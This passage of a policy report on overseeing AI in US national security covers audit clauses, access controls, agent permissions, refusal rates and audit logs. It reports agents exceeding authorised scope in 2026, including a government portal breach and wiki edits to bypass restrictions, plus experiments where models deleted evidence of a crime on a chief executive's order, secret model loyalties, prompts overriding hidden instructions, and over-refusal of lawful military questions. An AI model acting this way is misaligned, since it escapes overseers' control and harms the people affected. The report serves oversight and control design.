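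An audit clause gives a reviewer the right to see records before a leak has revealed where to look. The Pentagon's software instruction of August 2026 requires that authorities be able to audit and monitor approved AI services. How useful this is depends on who counts as an authority and what the contract requires the company to hand over. An "other transaction" agreement needs particular care because a right may not exist unless the parties include it.

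A contract for the analyst's system could include something like this:

> The agency, the company and every subcontractor must keep the usage records this contract requires for seven years, even if the contract ends sooner. The inspector general may inspect these records and any filter's settings, and test the deployed model, without permission from the office that uses it. The agency must record each change to the model or its filters, with the date and the name of the official who approved it. Cleared company staff may report a suspected breach directly to the inspector general, and neither party may penalise them for doing so.

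The inspector general needs access to the filters because prompt logs do not record what the filters were set to block at the time. The right to report gives engineers who work inside a command a lawful way to raise concerns about classified work. It would also protect a company that might otherwise fear the treatment Anthropic received.

The duty has to cover subcontractors because the model's maker may not have a direct contract with the agency. Claude, which Anthropic makes, reached classified networks partly through Maven, a military data system that Palantir runs. Tillipman notes that a separate commercial agreement between the two companies may govern how the military uses the model. If the audit clause appears only in the government's contract with one company, the other may hold records that the inspector general has no contractual right to see.

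The seven-year period matters most when an agency changes suppliers. After the designation, the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from every system and network. An investigator who later wants to know what the military asked Claude to do will need records that still exist after the software is gone.

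## Limiting who can use which model on which data

Access controls can prevent a breach because they apply when a person or program requests access, while records help investigators afterward. The controls work better against misuse by individuals than against misuse ordered from above, because the officials who control permissions can grant improper ones.

### Six checks on one request

The network first has to verify that the person logging in is the analyst. Agencies usually ask for a PIN and a smart card or similar device. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for US civilian agencies, grades logins at three levels, and the highest requires a secret key that nobody can copy off its device. Staff who lose a card can't work until someone replaces it. On busy shifts, colleagues may share a terminal that one of them has unlocked, and the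 log then shows the wrong person's name.

Next the system looks up her role. An administrator defines a role such as "shipping analyst", attaches permissions to it and assigns it to everyone with that job. Roles are easy to manage, but people accumulate them. When the analyst changes jobs, she gets the new role immediately because she cannot work without it, but nobody has an urgent reason to remove the old one. After four postings, she has far more access than any one of those jobs required. Agencies try to correct this by having managers review their staff's permissions once or twice a year, but a manager with 60 names to review may simply approve them all.

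Permissions by attribute are finer because they depend on facts about the analyst, the record and the circumstances. The system checks the analyst's clearance, whether inquiry 417 lists her as staff, whether the record concerns a US person, and whether she is in a secure office. She loses access on the day her name is removed from the inquiry's file. Labelling is expensive because someone has to mark millions of records correctly, and an old file may not show whether someone is a US person. If a label is wrong, the system applies the wrong rule without showing an error.

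Access permissions do not show why an analyst wants a record. Tax officials who snoop on their neighbours, for example, may hold every permission they need. A purpose check makes the analyst enter an inquiry number and a legal basis before each search for a US person, and the system can reject the search if the inquiry is closed or does not list her. This might add a minute to each search. An analyst who runs a hundred searches a day will soon paste in the same justification each time, so it helps to make her choose from the inquiry's approved questions.

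Access can also expire by itself, after a shift or 90 days, so nobody has to remember to remove it. But it may lapse during an overnight operation. An office that has had this happen will be tempted to ask for the longest period available and renew it automatically, which amounts to permanent access.

A second person, such as the lawyer in the rewritten surveillance rule, has to approve the riskiest requests. This is usually the most burdensome check, because it takes two people's time and the analyst has to wait. It fails when the approver stops reading the requests. A lawyer who has approved 2,000 requests and refused none may have careful colleagues, or she may be approving requests without reading them. The agency can find out by occasionally sending her a request that she ought to refuse.

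Under NIST's guidance on "zero trust", agencies check each request instead of trusting everyone already on the network. That matters on classified networks, where every user has a clearance. A clearance means the government trusts a person with secrets up to a certain level, but that person still needs a reason to see any particular file.

### When the model does the searching

When a model searches databases for an analyst, it is safer for it to have only her permissions. Giving the model one account with broad access is easier, but an analyst who cannot open personnel files can then ask the model to read them for her. OAuth, an existing standard, can limit the model to her permissions, and NIST staff are considering it for AI agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). After the analyst logs in, a server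 issues the software a token, a short-lived digital pass. The token can identify both her and the software and list what the software may do for her. Each database checks the token before releasing a record.

That check has to happen before any text reaches the model. Some developers instead write a hidden instruction telling the model to keep personnel files from junior staff. The model may misapply the instruction, or a user may write a prompt that gets the model to ignore it. By then the model has the file, and nothing else prevents disclosure.

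Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which documents are copied into a search index and the model retrieves passages from it. The copies need the same permissions as the originals, and those permissions have to stay current. If a manager takes the analyst off an inquiry at noon but the index doesn't update until midnight, she can still search the inquiry's files through the model for twelve hours. The NIST draft excludes from its scope both retrieval-augmented generation and models that work only from their training data.

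Once a model has been fine-tuned on an agency's files, access tokens can't control which users can draw on which files. A database can show a file to one user and hide it from another, but a model's weights don't store each file separately, so the agency can only set permissions for the model as a whole. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Pentagon data has already been used for fine-tuning.

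Suppose an agency wants to fine-tune a model on 50,000 reports, and 200 of them belong to a restricted programme. It can limit the finished model to people cleared for that programme, remove the 200 reports before training, or train separate versions for separate groups and then test and update each one. It would usually do better to keep sensitive records in a database and let the model retrieve them, because the agency can still delete a record or change who sees it.

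### Four permitted searches and a forbidden answer

Suppose inquiry 417 concerns military equipment missing from a port where the citizen works. The analyst asks the model whether his absences since June match the dates of the losses. The model runs four searches using her permissions.

| Search | Why she may run it | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Port entry records | The inquiry names him and lists her as staff | He was absent every third Thursday |
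| Road toll records | The inquiry covers his travel | On those mornings he left the motorway at the same exit |
| Business directory | Anyone may read it | The exit serves a cancer clinic and some warehouses |
| Card purchases | The inquiry covers his finances | He pays for parking beside the clinic and buys anti-nausea tablets |

The model reports that the absences match none of the losses and that the man is probably having chemotherapy. It inferred the chemotherapy by combining records, because no database contains his diagnosis. Reporting that inference without the lawyer's approval breaks the rewritten surveillance rule, but every permission check passed because each one covered only one set of records.

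A filter on the model's output would probably catch the word "chemotherapy", but it might miss a sentence saying that he visits the same address every third Thursday, from which the analyst could infer the treatment. The agency could also require approval before the model combines travel and purchase records about one US person. That would block this answer, but also many legitimate ones, because investigators often need to combine those records.

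The model could disclose less by reporting only that the absences follow a regular pattern unrelated to the losses, which is all the inquiry needs to know. The system could withhold the explanation of the pattern unless the lawyer approves its release. The model would still have to separate the answer from the explanation, so someone has to test it on cases where the correct division is known.

Under US classification rules, items that are each unclassified can become classified together if the combination reveals a secret that none of them reveals alone. An official can make that judgement about a document before it circulates, but a model may produce thousands of new combinations a day. Booth and colleagues ask how an agency should grade data that an agent has combined, and how it should decide whether the user may see the result. Their draft, a request for comments, does not answer either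 question. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST was still discussing its next steps in November.

### The people who can change the system

An ordinary user can misuse only what her account can reach, but an administrator can change those limits for every account. He may also be able to replace the model, rewrite the hidden instructions that the software adds to each prompt, and loosen the filters. He could raise the analysts' limit from 25 US persons to 2,500 without searching for anyone himself, and the analysts would see no warning. Deleting the hidden instruction to leave out people's religion would change the answers without changing anyone's permissions.

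Separation of duties divides such power among several people. One administrator proposes a change, another approves it and a third installs it, and none of them can edit the log. The software can enforce this by blocking any change that lacks approval from a different account. Each change request should include the old setting, the new one, the reason and the test results.

A computer can then check every night that the approved version is running. It calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compares it with the one on record. When the agency switches models, it also needs to run the same test prompts before and after, because two models can respond differently to identical instructions.

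Requiring more than one administrator to approve a change causes delay, which is dangerous when a security flaw needs an urgent fix. A small office may have only two administrators with the right clearance. Agencies therefore need an emergency route. For example, the system could let one administrator act alone, but immediately alert someone outside the office and reverse the change after 24 hours unless others approve it. If staff use this route every week, the ordinary procedure isn't working.

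Requiring two administrators to approve a change gives little protection against a commander's order if both report to that commander. For filters and for permissions covering US persons, one approver should work outside that commander's chain of command, such as in the agency's civil liberties office.

### What the NSA did after Snowden

NIST's catalogue of security controls included separation of duties and least privilege (giving each account only the access its work requires) long before agencies had frontier models. The NSA's experience shows how hard these controls are to put into practice. According to the Pentagon's inspector general, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million of the agency's documents between August 2012 and May 2013. After his disclosures in June 2013, the NSA drew up 40 "Secure-the-Net" measures. Two years later, it told the congressional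 intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of them.

*NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), a Department of Defense Inspector General audit requested by Congress, examined seven measures that the auditors thought carried higher risk. The auditors visited four sites: the NSA's headquarters, its Texas and Utah centres and a university laboratory in North Carolina.

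| What the NSA promised | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Tiers of administrator access, matched to tasks | Done |
| A count of system administrators | Done |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; unlocked server racks and other equipment at three sites |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users still lacked it |
| Fewer people with privileged access | Not achieved; the number rose |
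| Fewer people who may move data on removable media | Not achieved; the number rose |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not fully in place |

The NSA took privileged access away from users who did not need it, but it could not show that it had reduced the total number of privileged users. It had marked the reduction complete in July 2013, but when auditors asked for the figures before and after, officials could not produce them. The original count had been in a manually kept spreadsheet that the agency no longer had. The NSA had removed access from some users, made them reapply and treated the resulting baseline as a reduction, but the number then rose steadily.

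Something similar happened with removable media, where the list of authorized users had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 the NSA made everyone reapply, compared the number of applications with an old estimate it could not support, and declared a reduction in users. Approvals rose over the next twelve months. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, officials sometimes reported a measure complete before writing the internal report on it.

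The NSA accepted all the recommendations, though the auditors thought some of its replies were incomplete. The agency called its rapid progress "a good news story". Its technology director said that staff had acted quickly because of the urgency and that eliminating all insider risk was not feasible. The auditors accepted both points but thought the agency should still have had a strategy with a way to measure results.

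The audit describes 2016, and the NSA may have fixed these problems since. Government Executive (2017) covered a redacted version of the report, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act request. That version blacks out the numbers of privileged users, so the public can see that the total rose but not by how much.

The same weakness could easily appear in an AI system. A promise to limit how many people can change a model or its filters means little unless the agency records the starting number and gives it to someone outside the technology office. The record should list accounts as well as people, because one administrator may have several.

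### Permissions for agents

An agent needs its own account, because if it works through the analyst's, nobody can later tell which searches she made and which the agent made. The agent's account should be linked to hers, so that the agent can reach only data that both accounts are allowed to access. For inquiry 417, the agent might read the four databases and write to one draft folder. It would have no access to email, and its account would close when the task ended. The log would record each tool call under both identities.

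Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a person because, as Booth and colleagues point out, nobody may be able to predict which actions a task will require. The agency can start with narrow access and make the agent stop and ask for more, but after several interruptions a developer will be tempted to grant broad access. Permissions can also change during a task. For example, an agent could lose the ability to send messages as soon as it has read a record about a US person. Next Generation Access Control, another standard that NIST is considering, supports such changes.

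A person should approve any action by an AI agent that the agency cannot easily undo, such as deleting records, moving files to another network or sending a message outside the agency. Before a message is sent, the approver needs to see its exact text and recipients, since the agent's summary of its own plan may be wrong. Approvers will stop reading requests if there are too many, so the list of actions that require approval has to be short.

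Each agent also needs a named owner who is responsible for it. Soldiers change posts often, so when an agent's owner leaves, a platform like GenAI.mil should suspend the agent until someone else takes responsibility for it.

Pistillo and colleagues want the government to treat AI models as insiders, like employees who could misuse their access. Most existing rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or "personnel", so a programme that watches for disloyal or careless staff may not cover an AI agent with the same access. They recommend testing models in the conditions where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and setting out in advance which behaviour will lead to a model losing its access.

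Pistillo and colleagues make sensible recommendations, but they go too far in calling the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. An agency can suspend every copy of an agent within seconds and confine it in ways that no employee would accept. But a fault in one model can appear in thousands of agents at once. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence for sabotage and deception comes from laboratory tests designed to provoke it, and that models may not behave this way in use.

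### Agents that went beyond their limits in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents reached systems outside their authorised scope. In May, OpenAI agents doing web-retrieval tasks began posting on a German programming wiki and continued after its administrator started deleting their pages. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI had meant the agents only to read the internet, but its controls did not enforce that limit.

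In July, OpenAI models under test reached the internet and other organisations' systems. OpenAI attributes this partly to weaknesses in shared infrastructure, so the test environment was not completely separated from everything around it. In a different test, the security firm Irregular meant to isolate the models, but a configuration error gave them internet access.

According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some filters during its own tests to measure what the models could do. After an incident there, the institute began building network controls that restrict when agents can go online, and monitoring that should block a harmful agent in real time (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

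In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal for researchers, on 19 June, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The portal blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent still obtained non-public files. These included internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor.

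The outdated portal did not properly separate its public service from its internal files. OpenAI's agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, and nothing outside the model forced it to stop when the portal refused its requests. Australian systems did not detect the breach.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. It emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff did not check until the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. In November Australia said it would make AI companies report such behaviour immediately (CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after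 OpenAI agent breached government website*) and announced plans for an AI safety regulator (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)).

None of these agents was doing an agency's ordinary work, and several were running without their normal safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a government agent will exceed its permissions. They are better evidence of how access limits should be designed. An agent may exceed a limit that exists only in an instruction or in a developer's intentions, so the network and the databases have to enforce it as well.

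### Who sets the security rules

The Committee on National Security Systems, which President Trump re-established in NSPM-12, sets the minimum security rules for US national security systems. Under that memorandum, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), NIST's standards are the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise, and agencies must comply with the committee's directives. In an emergency, the NSA's director can order an agency to take "any lawful action" to protect a system, even one that a contractor runs. That power would presumably cover disconnecting a dangerous AI agent from a classified cloud.

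The director also assesses the security of other agencies' systems, but must tell an agency's chief information officer before examining one, so the agency's leaders can learn of an inspection in advance. The memorandum's measures also may not "impede the conduct or support of" Pentagon or intelligence activities. Read literally, that could rule out almost any approval that makes an analyst wait. A more reasonable reading is that security staff may not block operations, but the text names nobody outside the executive branch to decide which reading applies.

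The memorandum is mainly about threats to the systems themselves, and an analyst who uses valid permissions for an improper purpose has not broken into a system. It gave the NSA's director until 11 August to propose new incident-reporting standards, including the threshold at which an agency must report. It does not specify whether that threshold will cover misuse by authorised users.

NIST's work on agents may not close the gap either. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples, which would not automatically become binding. NIST's existing catalogue already applies least privilege to software that acts for a user, but each agency still decides how much access an agent needs.

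## Deciding whether the model itself should refuse

If a commander opens a sham inquiry and lists an analyst as staff, every permission check passes and the model can start profiling a citizen for her. The model could still refuse, which would stop the work before anyone is harmed, even if no supervisor or auditor noticed the abuse. But relying on the model to refuse leaves a judgement about legality to software that a private company trained, and a mistaken refusal can delay urgent work.

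### Where a refusal comes from

Models learn most refusals in training, when people compare pairs of replies and the company trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The company may also publish the values it is training for. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic's constitution for Claude requires the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic also told TIME that it has "some models built for specialized uses that don't fully fit this constitution". *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* concludes that the constitution does not govern the Pentagon's models, but the quotation supports a weaker claim, because it doesn't specify which parts of the constitution the specialized models depart from.

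A refusal can also come from the standing instructions that the operator's software adds to each prompt, or from a filter, which is a separate program that reads the request or the reply and blocks it. When a filter blocks a request or reply, the user may get a blank reply with no explanation.

On a classified network, different organisations may control these parts. The company sets the trained behaviour before delivery. If the agency then fine-tunes the model, that may change what it refuses, so someone has to test it again. The agency or its contractor usually writes the standing instructions. The contract determines who runs the filters. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning its filters and related safeguards, and that it does not give the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off".

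*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) points out that filters are much easier to change or remove than trained behaviour. An outsider who wants to know what a system will refuse therefore has to ask both which model it runs and who can edit its filters and instructions.

### Two errors behind one number

A refusal rate is the share of a fixed list of requests that a model declines, so it depends heavily on the list. FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, had US Army veterans write 221 legitimate questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might classify as unsafe. Of 31 public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most, about two-thirds. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2%. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a different test of military questions, Qwen 3 Next 80B refused 1.7% and Claude 4.5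 Haiku 1.1%. The veterans had chosen questions likely to provoke a refusal, so the EdgeRunner figures do not show how often models would refuse a soldier's ordinary requests.

Testers also disagree about what counts as a refusal. FitzGerald and colleagues search each reply for phrases such as "I can't". A second model then separates refusals on grounds of safety or policy from vague replies that avoid the question and from admissions that the tested model lacks the information. Blank replies get their own category because they probably come from a filter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% of the veterans' questions outright, avoided 6.5% and returned nothing for 12.8%. Counting only outright refusals would miss more than a third of the questions it failed to answer.

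A refusal rate also doesn't show whether the model refused the right requests. Suppose an agency's lawyers write 1,000 test requests, 900 lawful and 100 unlawful, and try them on three models.

| Model | All requests refused | Lawful work refused | Unlawful work performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| B | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 10 of 900 (1.1%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
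| C | None | None | 100 of 100 (100%) |

A and B refuse requests at the same rate, but A does no better than chance. C never frustrates its users, but it carries out every unlawful request.

In real use, unlawful requests will be much rarer than in the test. If one request in 10,000 is unlawful, model B would correctly refuse 90 requests in a million and wrongly refuse about 11,000. Fewer than one refusal in a hundred would be right, even though B is a good model, and its users would probably ask for the refusals to stop.

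*WARBENCH* (2026), which tests models on 136 military scenarios, shows that a model that refuses more often can still score lower for legal compliance on the scenarios it answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 10.3% of the scenarios and scored 85.0% on the rest, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% and scored 92.0%.

Someone also has to decide which test requests are unlawful. For *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025), two people checked a sample of instructions written to be illegal. They confirmed that about 98% of the American instructions and 91% of the Chinese ones were illegal. Lawyers would disagree much more often about real intelligence work, so an agency should report disputed cases separately instead of classifying them as lawful or unlawful.

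### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon has asked in writing for AI models that refuse less often. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a heavily redacted update to OpenAI's prototype contract, labelled version P00003. The update requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". The released text does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

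OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Its spokesperson said that the document appears to be an early draft, that the company rejected the phrase and that the department removed it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

There are reasons to question that account. The Intercept asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document with the phrase was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The classified agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but officials redacted all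 of its text.

The parties may have signed a different text under the same version number, and the Pentagon may have released the wrong one. Only the final document would settle this. But the Pentagon clearly wanted the phrase at some point, since OpenAI said in its own denial that the department proposed it.

The request may have been innocent, because a military buyer has good reason to want fewer refusals if public models refuse most of the questions that veterans consider routine. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". The wording allows either reading because it gives one number for two kinds of error. A better clause would set two limits, such as refusing at most 1% of lawful requests and performing at most 5% of clearly unlawful ones. The inspector general could hold the test set, so that neither the company nor the office using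 the model could tune the system to pass.

### The case for refusal

Unlawful programmes have usually needed many people, and some of them objected or talked, like the postal inspector who ended the CIA's mail opening in New York. If software can do most of the work, officials need fewer people to cooperate, and fewer people could expose them.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which makes a legal argument, uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its superior and obeys the law only when breaking it would get the superior into trouble. An official who follows an illegal order risks prison and sometimes a lawsuit, but an AI agent risks neither.

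They give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a disrespectful prisoner, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but if an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, he cannot sue it because it is not a legal person. The state may be immune, and the medical staff have done nothing wrong because the agent deceived them, so he could be left with no remedy.

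O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require "law-following AI" in high-stakes settings such as government. These agents would serve their users loyally but refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Just as the law already bars some offenders from the FBI and the armed forces, they would bar AI agents from certain government roles unless the agents had been shown to follow the law. A shorter essay, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), argues that the government must check this before giving agents any power. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the details, which are still unsettled. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

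*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to the seizure of power. A leader who wants to overthrow a democracy currently needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems, loyal only to the leader, could replace these people. It also warns that developers could build secret loyalties into a model, and that a small group could gain sole access to the most powerful systems. Trained refusals might stop a leader who openly orders an ordinary model to help, but they would do little against a group that trains its own model, or against a hidden loyalty, which a model's builders could design to pass the tests.

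People are not a dependable safeguard either, as the telegraph companies' thirty years of cooperation showed, but a direct comparison suggests that machines are worse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions. Adding a specific prohibition to the task reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The instructions involved cheating, so the result may not apply to an official's order to spy on someone.

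### The case against refusal

A model can judge a request only by the words and records it receives. A question about where insurgents hide roadside bombs could come from an insurgent or from the engineer who has to clear the road.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that models can already reason about statutes somewhat reliably, and that future agents could look up changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. That answers the worry that a model cannot understand the law, but the analyst's case depends on a fact that legal reasoning cannot reveal, which is that inquiry 417 is a sham.

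Secret legal opinions make it harder to decide whether the model should refuse. A model that relies on public statutes may refuse a programme that government lawyers have approved in secret. If the agency adds the secret opinion to the model's instructions, the model may act on reasoning that the government later withdraws, as it did with the surveillance opinions of 2001.

Wrong refusals can also be dangerous. In *ARMOR 2025*, the few refusals tended to cluster in high-consequence questions, such as those about when troops may engage a target and how they must treat detainees. A soldier asking how to treat a prisoner lawfully needs an answer. FitzGerald and colleagues say that a model must never refuse a legitimate military query. That rule doesn't help when the model can't determine whether a query is legitimate.

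A model's refusals also depend on whose values it applies. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) objects to developers imposing their own idea of harmlessness on an agent that owes loyalty to its user, and proposes that the agent stay loyal unless an action would break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues want something similar. A refusal based on a statute is easier to defend than one based on company policy, because elected legislators wrote the statute. But the company still trains the model that interprets the statute, and training can produce differences in refusals that have no basis in any statute. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests in eight languages and found that individual models refused much more often in some languages than in others.

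The objection that a model has no authority to overrule a commander is weaker because a refusal does not cancel the order. The commander can still assign the work to people, who can ask what it is for and are answerable for what they do. That restores the reluctance that O'Keefe and colleagues want to preserve. Relying on people works well for an order to profile 10,000 citizens, which would take analysts months, but not for a unit under fire that has no time to find another source. It will work less well everywhere if agencies stop employing people who can do these jobs by hand.

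Relying on a model to refuse also differs from relying on a workforce, where an improper order passes through many people and any one of them may object. Copies of the same model tend to share the same faults, so a model that wrongly obeys will probably do so in every office that uses it. Suppliers also have reason to train refusals away, since the appeals court held Claude's refusals at one agency against Anthropic. Agencies can choose among models that differ widely in how often they refuse. In *PowerBench*, models refused between 1.0% and 35.1% of the requests to shift power.

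### Experiments with unlawful orders

Few published experiments test whether a model will obey an unlawful order from a government official. The closest evidence comes from invented companies.

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes a fictional cryptocurrency firm where an AI agent monitors staff messages and can delete them. Its instructions are to obey the chief executive and, above all, keep the firm profitable. An employee discovers fraud, plans to tell the federal authorities and goes to confront the chief executive in the basement. He then messages a colleague that he is trapped and bleeding. The chief executive tells the agent he has dealt with the employee "permanently" and orders it to delete the employee's messages from that day.

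Rivasseau ran this test ten times on each of 16 models in January 2026 and classified the 160 responses by hand. The agent deleted evidence in 105 of them. In 85 of those, it first wrote reasoning that acknowledged the fraud or the violence. Twelve models deleted evidence at least once, and seven did so every time. The other four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2, never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs, while GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company, deleted the messages in all ten.

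This was one scenario, with instructions that pushed the model towards obedience, and companies have since released newer models. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Still, the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 shows that results for one version are a poor guide to the next, so an agency needs to test each new version before staff use it.

*PowerBench* is broader but only partly about unlawful conduct. Martorell and colleagues sent 24 models 576 requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else, with 13.8% refused when the loser was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. They also refused power-shifting requests more often in a government setting than in the average setting. The requests name no method, so helping with them would not necessarily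 break any law. But the results are worrying for the analyst's case, because the models protect a single citizen much less than a society.

Pressure from superiors also affects whether agents follow rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested agents on a rule backed by fines. Compliance collapsed across the models when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption or when the board had ordered cost cuts. Both situations resemble the conditions for directed misuse.

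Agents can also break the law without any such order. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gives agents user requests and checks whether their tool calls comply with EU law. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed within the law in 55.3% of cases, and the worst scored 27.4 points lower. If the request itself is lawful, the model has no reason to refuse at the start, so the system has to check each tool call as the agent makes it.

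### Between refusing and obeying

An agency could have the model refuse only requests that are clearly illegal. This rule fits Rivasseau's scenario, where the messages showed the crime and the order was to hide it, and it keeps wrongful refusals rare. But officials rarely describe an unlawful purpose in writing, and the model would accept the analyst's request.

The model could instead ask for a recorded authorisation before it continues. It would then need to check only that the right person has approved the search, not decide whether the search is lawful. The model should not make that check alone, because in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents complied with most requests from people who had no authority over them, and disclosed 124 email records. Separate software should look for an approval that the lawyer entered under her own login, and should ignore any claim of authority in the prompt.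 A willing lawyer can still approve an improper search, but the approval will be recorded under her name.

The remaining option is for the model to comply and flag the request to a reviewer. This suits urgent work because nobody has to wait, but the commander may have the profile before anyone reads the flag. There may also be too many flags to review. If model B flagged requests instead of refusing them, it would produce about 11,200 flags per million requests. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need more than 900 hours to find the 90 that matter. The reviewer also has to be someone the commander does not control.

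The best choice depends on how long the work can wait and whether anyone can undo the harm:

| Request | Response | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the log of last week's searches | Refuse | Deleting it destroys evidence, and the work can wait |
| Profile a named US person | Ask for a recorded authorisation | Legality depends on facts outside the prompt, and a few hours' delay is usually tolerable |
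| Plan an evacuation route under fire | Comply, and flag anything unusual | Delay could kill people, and a reviewer can examine the request later |

The agency should put these categories in its written policy rather than leave the company to choose them through training. The list of requests the model always refuses should be short and concrete. Deleting audit logs can be on the list because software can detect that action without information about why someone requested it. The model lacks the facts to judge whether surveillance is lawful, so "unlawful surveillance" cannot be on the list.

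## Keeping logs that are complete and hard to alter

Reviewers need an audit log that has enough detail to reconstruct an event and that nobody can change or delete without their noticing. Even if a model refuses to delete a log, an administrator could still delete it himself.

### What one record has to hold

In inquiry 417, the analyst asked about the port worker, and the model's final answer was that he was probably having chemotherapy. A reviewer needs ten pieces of information to reconstruct what happened. The entries here are illustrative.

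| Field | Entry | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| User | Analyst 2291, smart-card login, 14 October, 09:42; agent account A-77, linked to hers | Who asked, and whether she or the agent ran each search |
| Stated purpose | Inquiry 417, question 3: do the worker's absences match the losses? | Whether the inquiry was open and named him |
| Authorisation | On the inquiry's staff since 2 September; approval to report health: none | What she was entitled to receive |
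| Prompt | Full text, with the attached list of loss dates | What she asked for |
| Standing instructions | Version 12, full text, including the ban on reporting health without approval | Whether an administrator had removed the ban |
| Model version | Supplier's version 4.2, not fine-tuned; filter settings 8 | Which model and filter to test again |
| Data retrieved | 61 port entries, 38 toll records, 1 directory page, 214 card purchases; 1 US person | Whether she was near the limit of 25 people |
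| Tool calls | Four searches, each with its query, time and result | Whether the agent went beyond the question |
| Output | Full text, including the sentence about chemotherapy | Whether the answer broke a rule |
| Later use | Copied into a draft at 09:51; emailed to her commander at 10:20 | Who now knows about the illness |

The reviewer can see that the model reported a man's illness and that nobody had approved the disclosure. The analyst had not asked about the man's health, and the standing instructions still banned reporting it. The model did not follow that instruction and the filter did not catch the disclosure, so the agency should start by fixing those two failures.

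The last field is the hardest to fill. Software can record that someone copied, printed or sent a text, but not that they read it aloud in a meeting. An agency can narrow this gap by requiring every report that relies on a model's output to cite the record number, so that investigators can trace a decision back to the searches behind it.

A chat transcript contains only the prompt and the output, so a reviewer cannot tell from it whether an administrator had deleted the ban on reporting health or whether a colleague was sitting at the analyst's terminal. Asking the model the same question again will not recover this information, because most models' output is partly random and the supplier may have withdrawn the version that answered.

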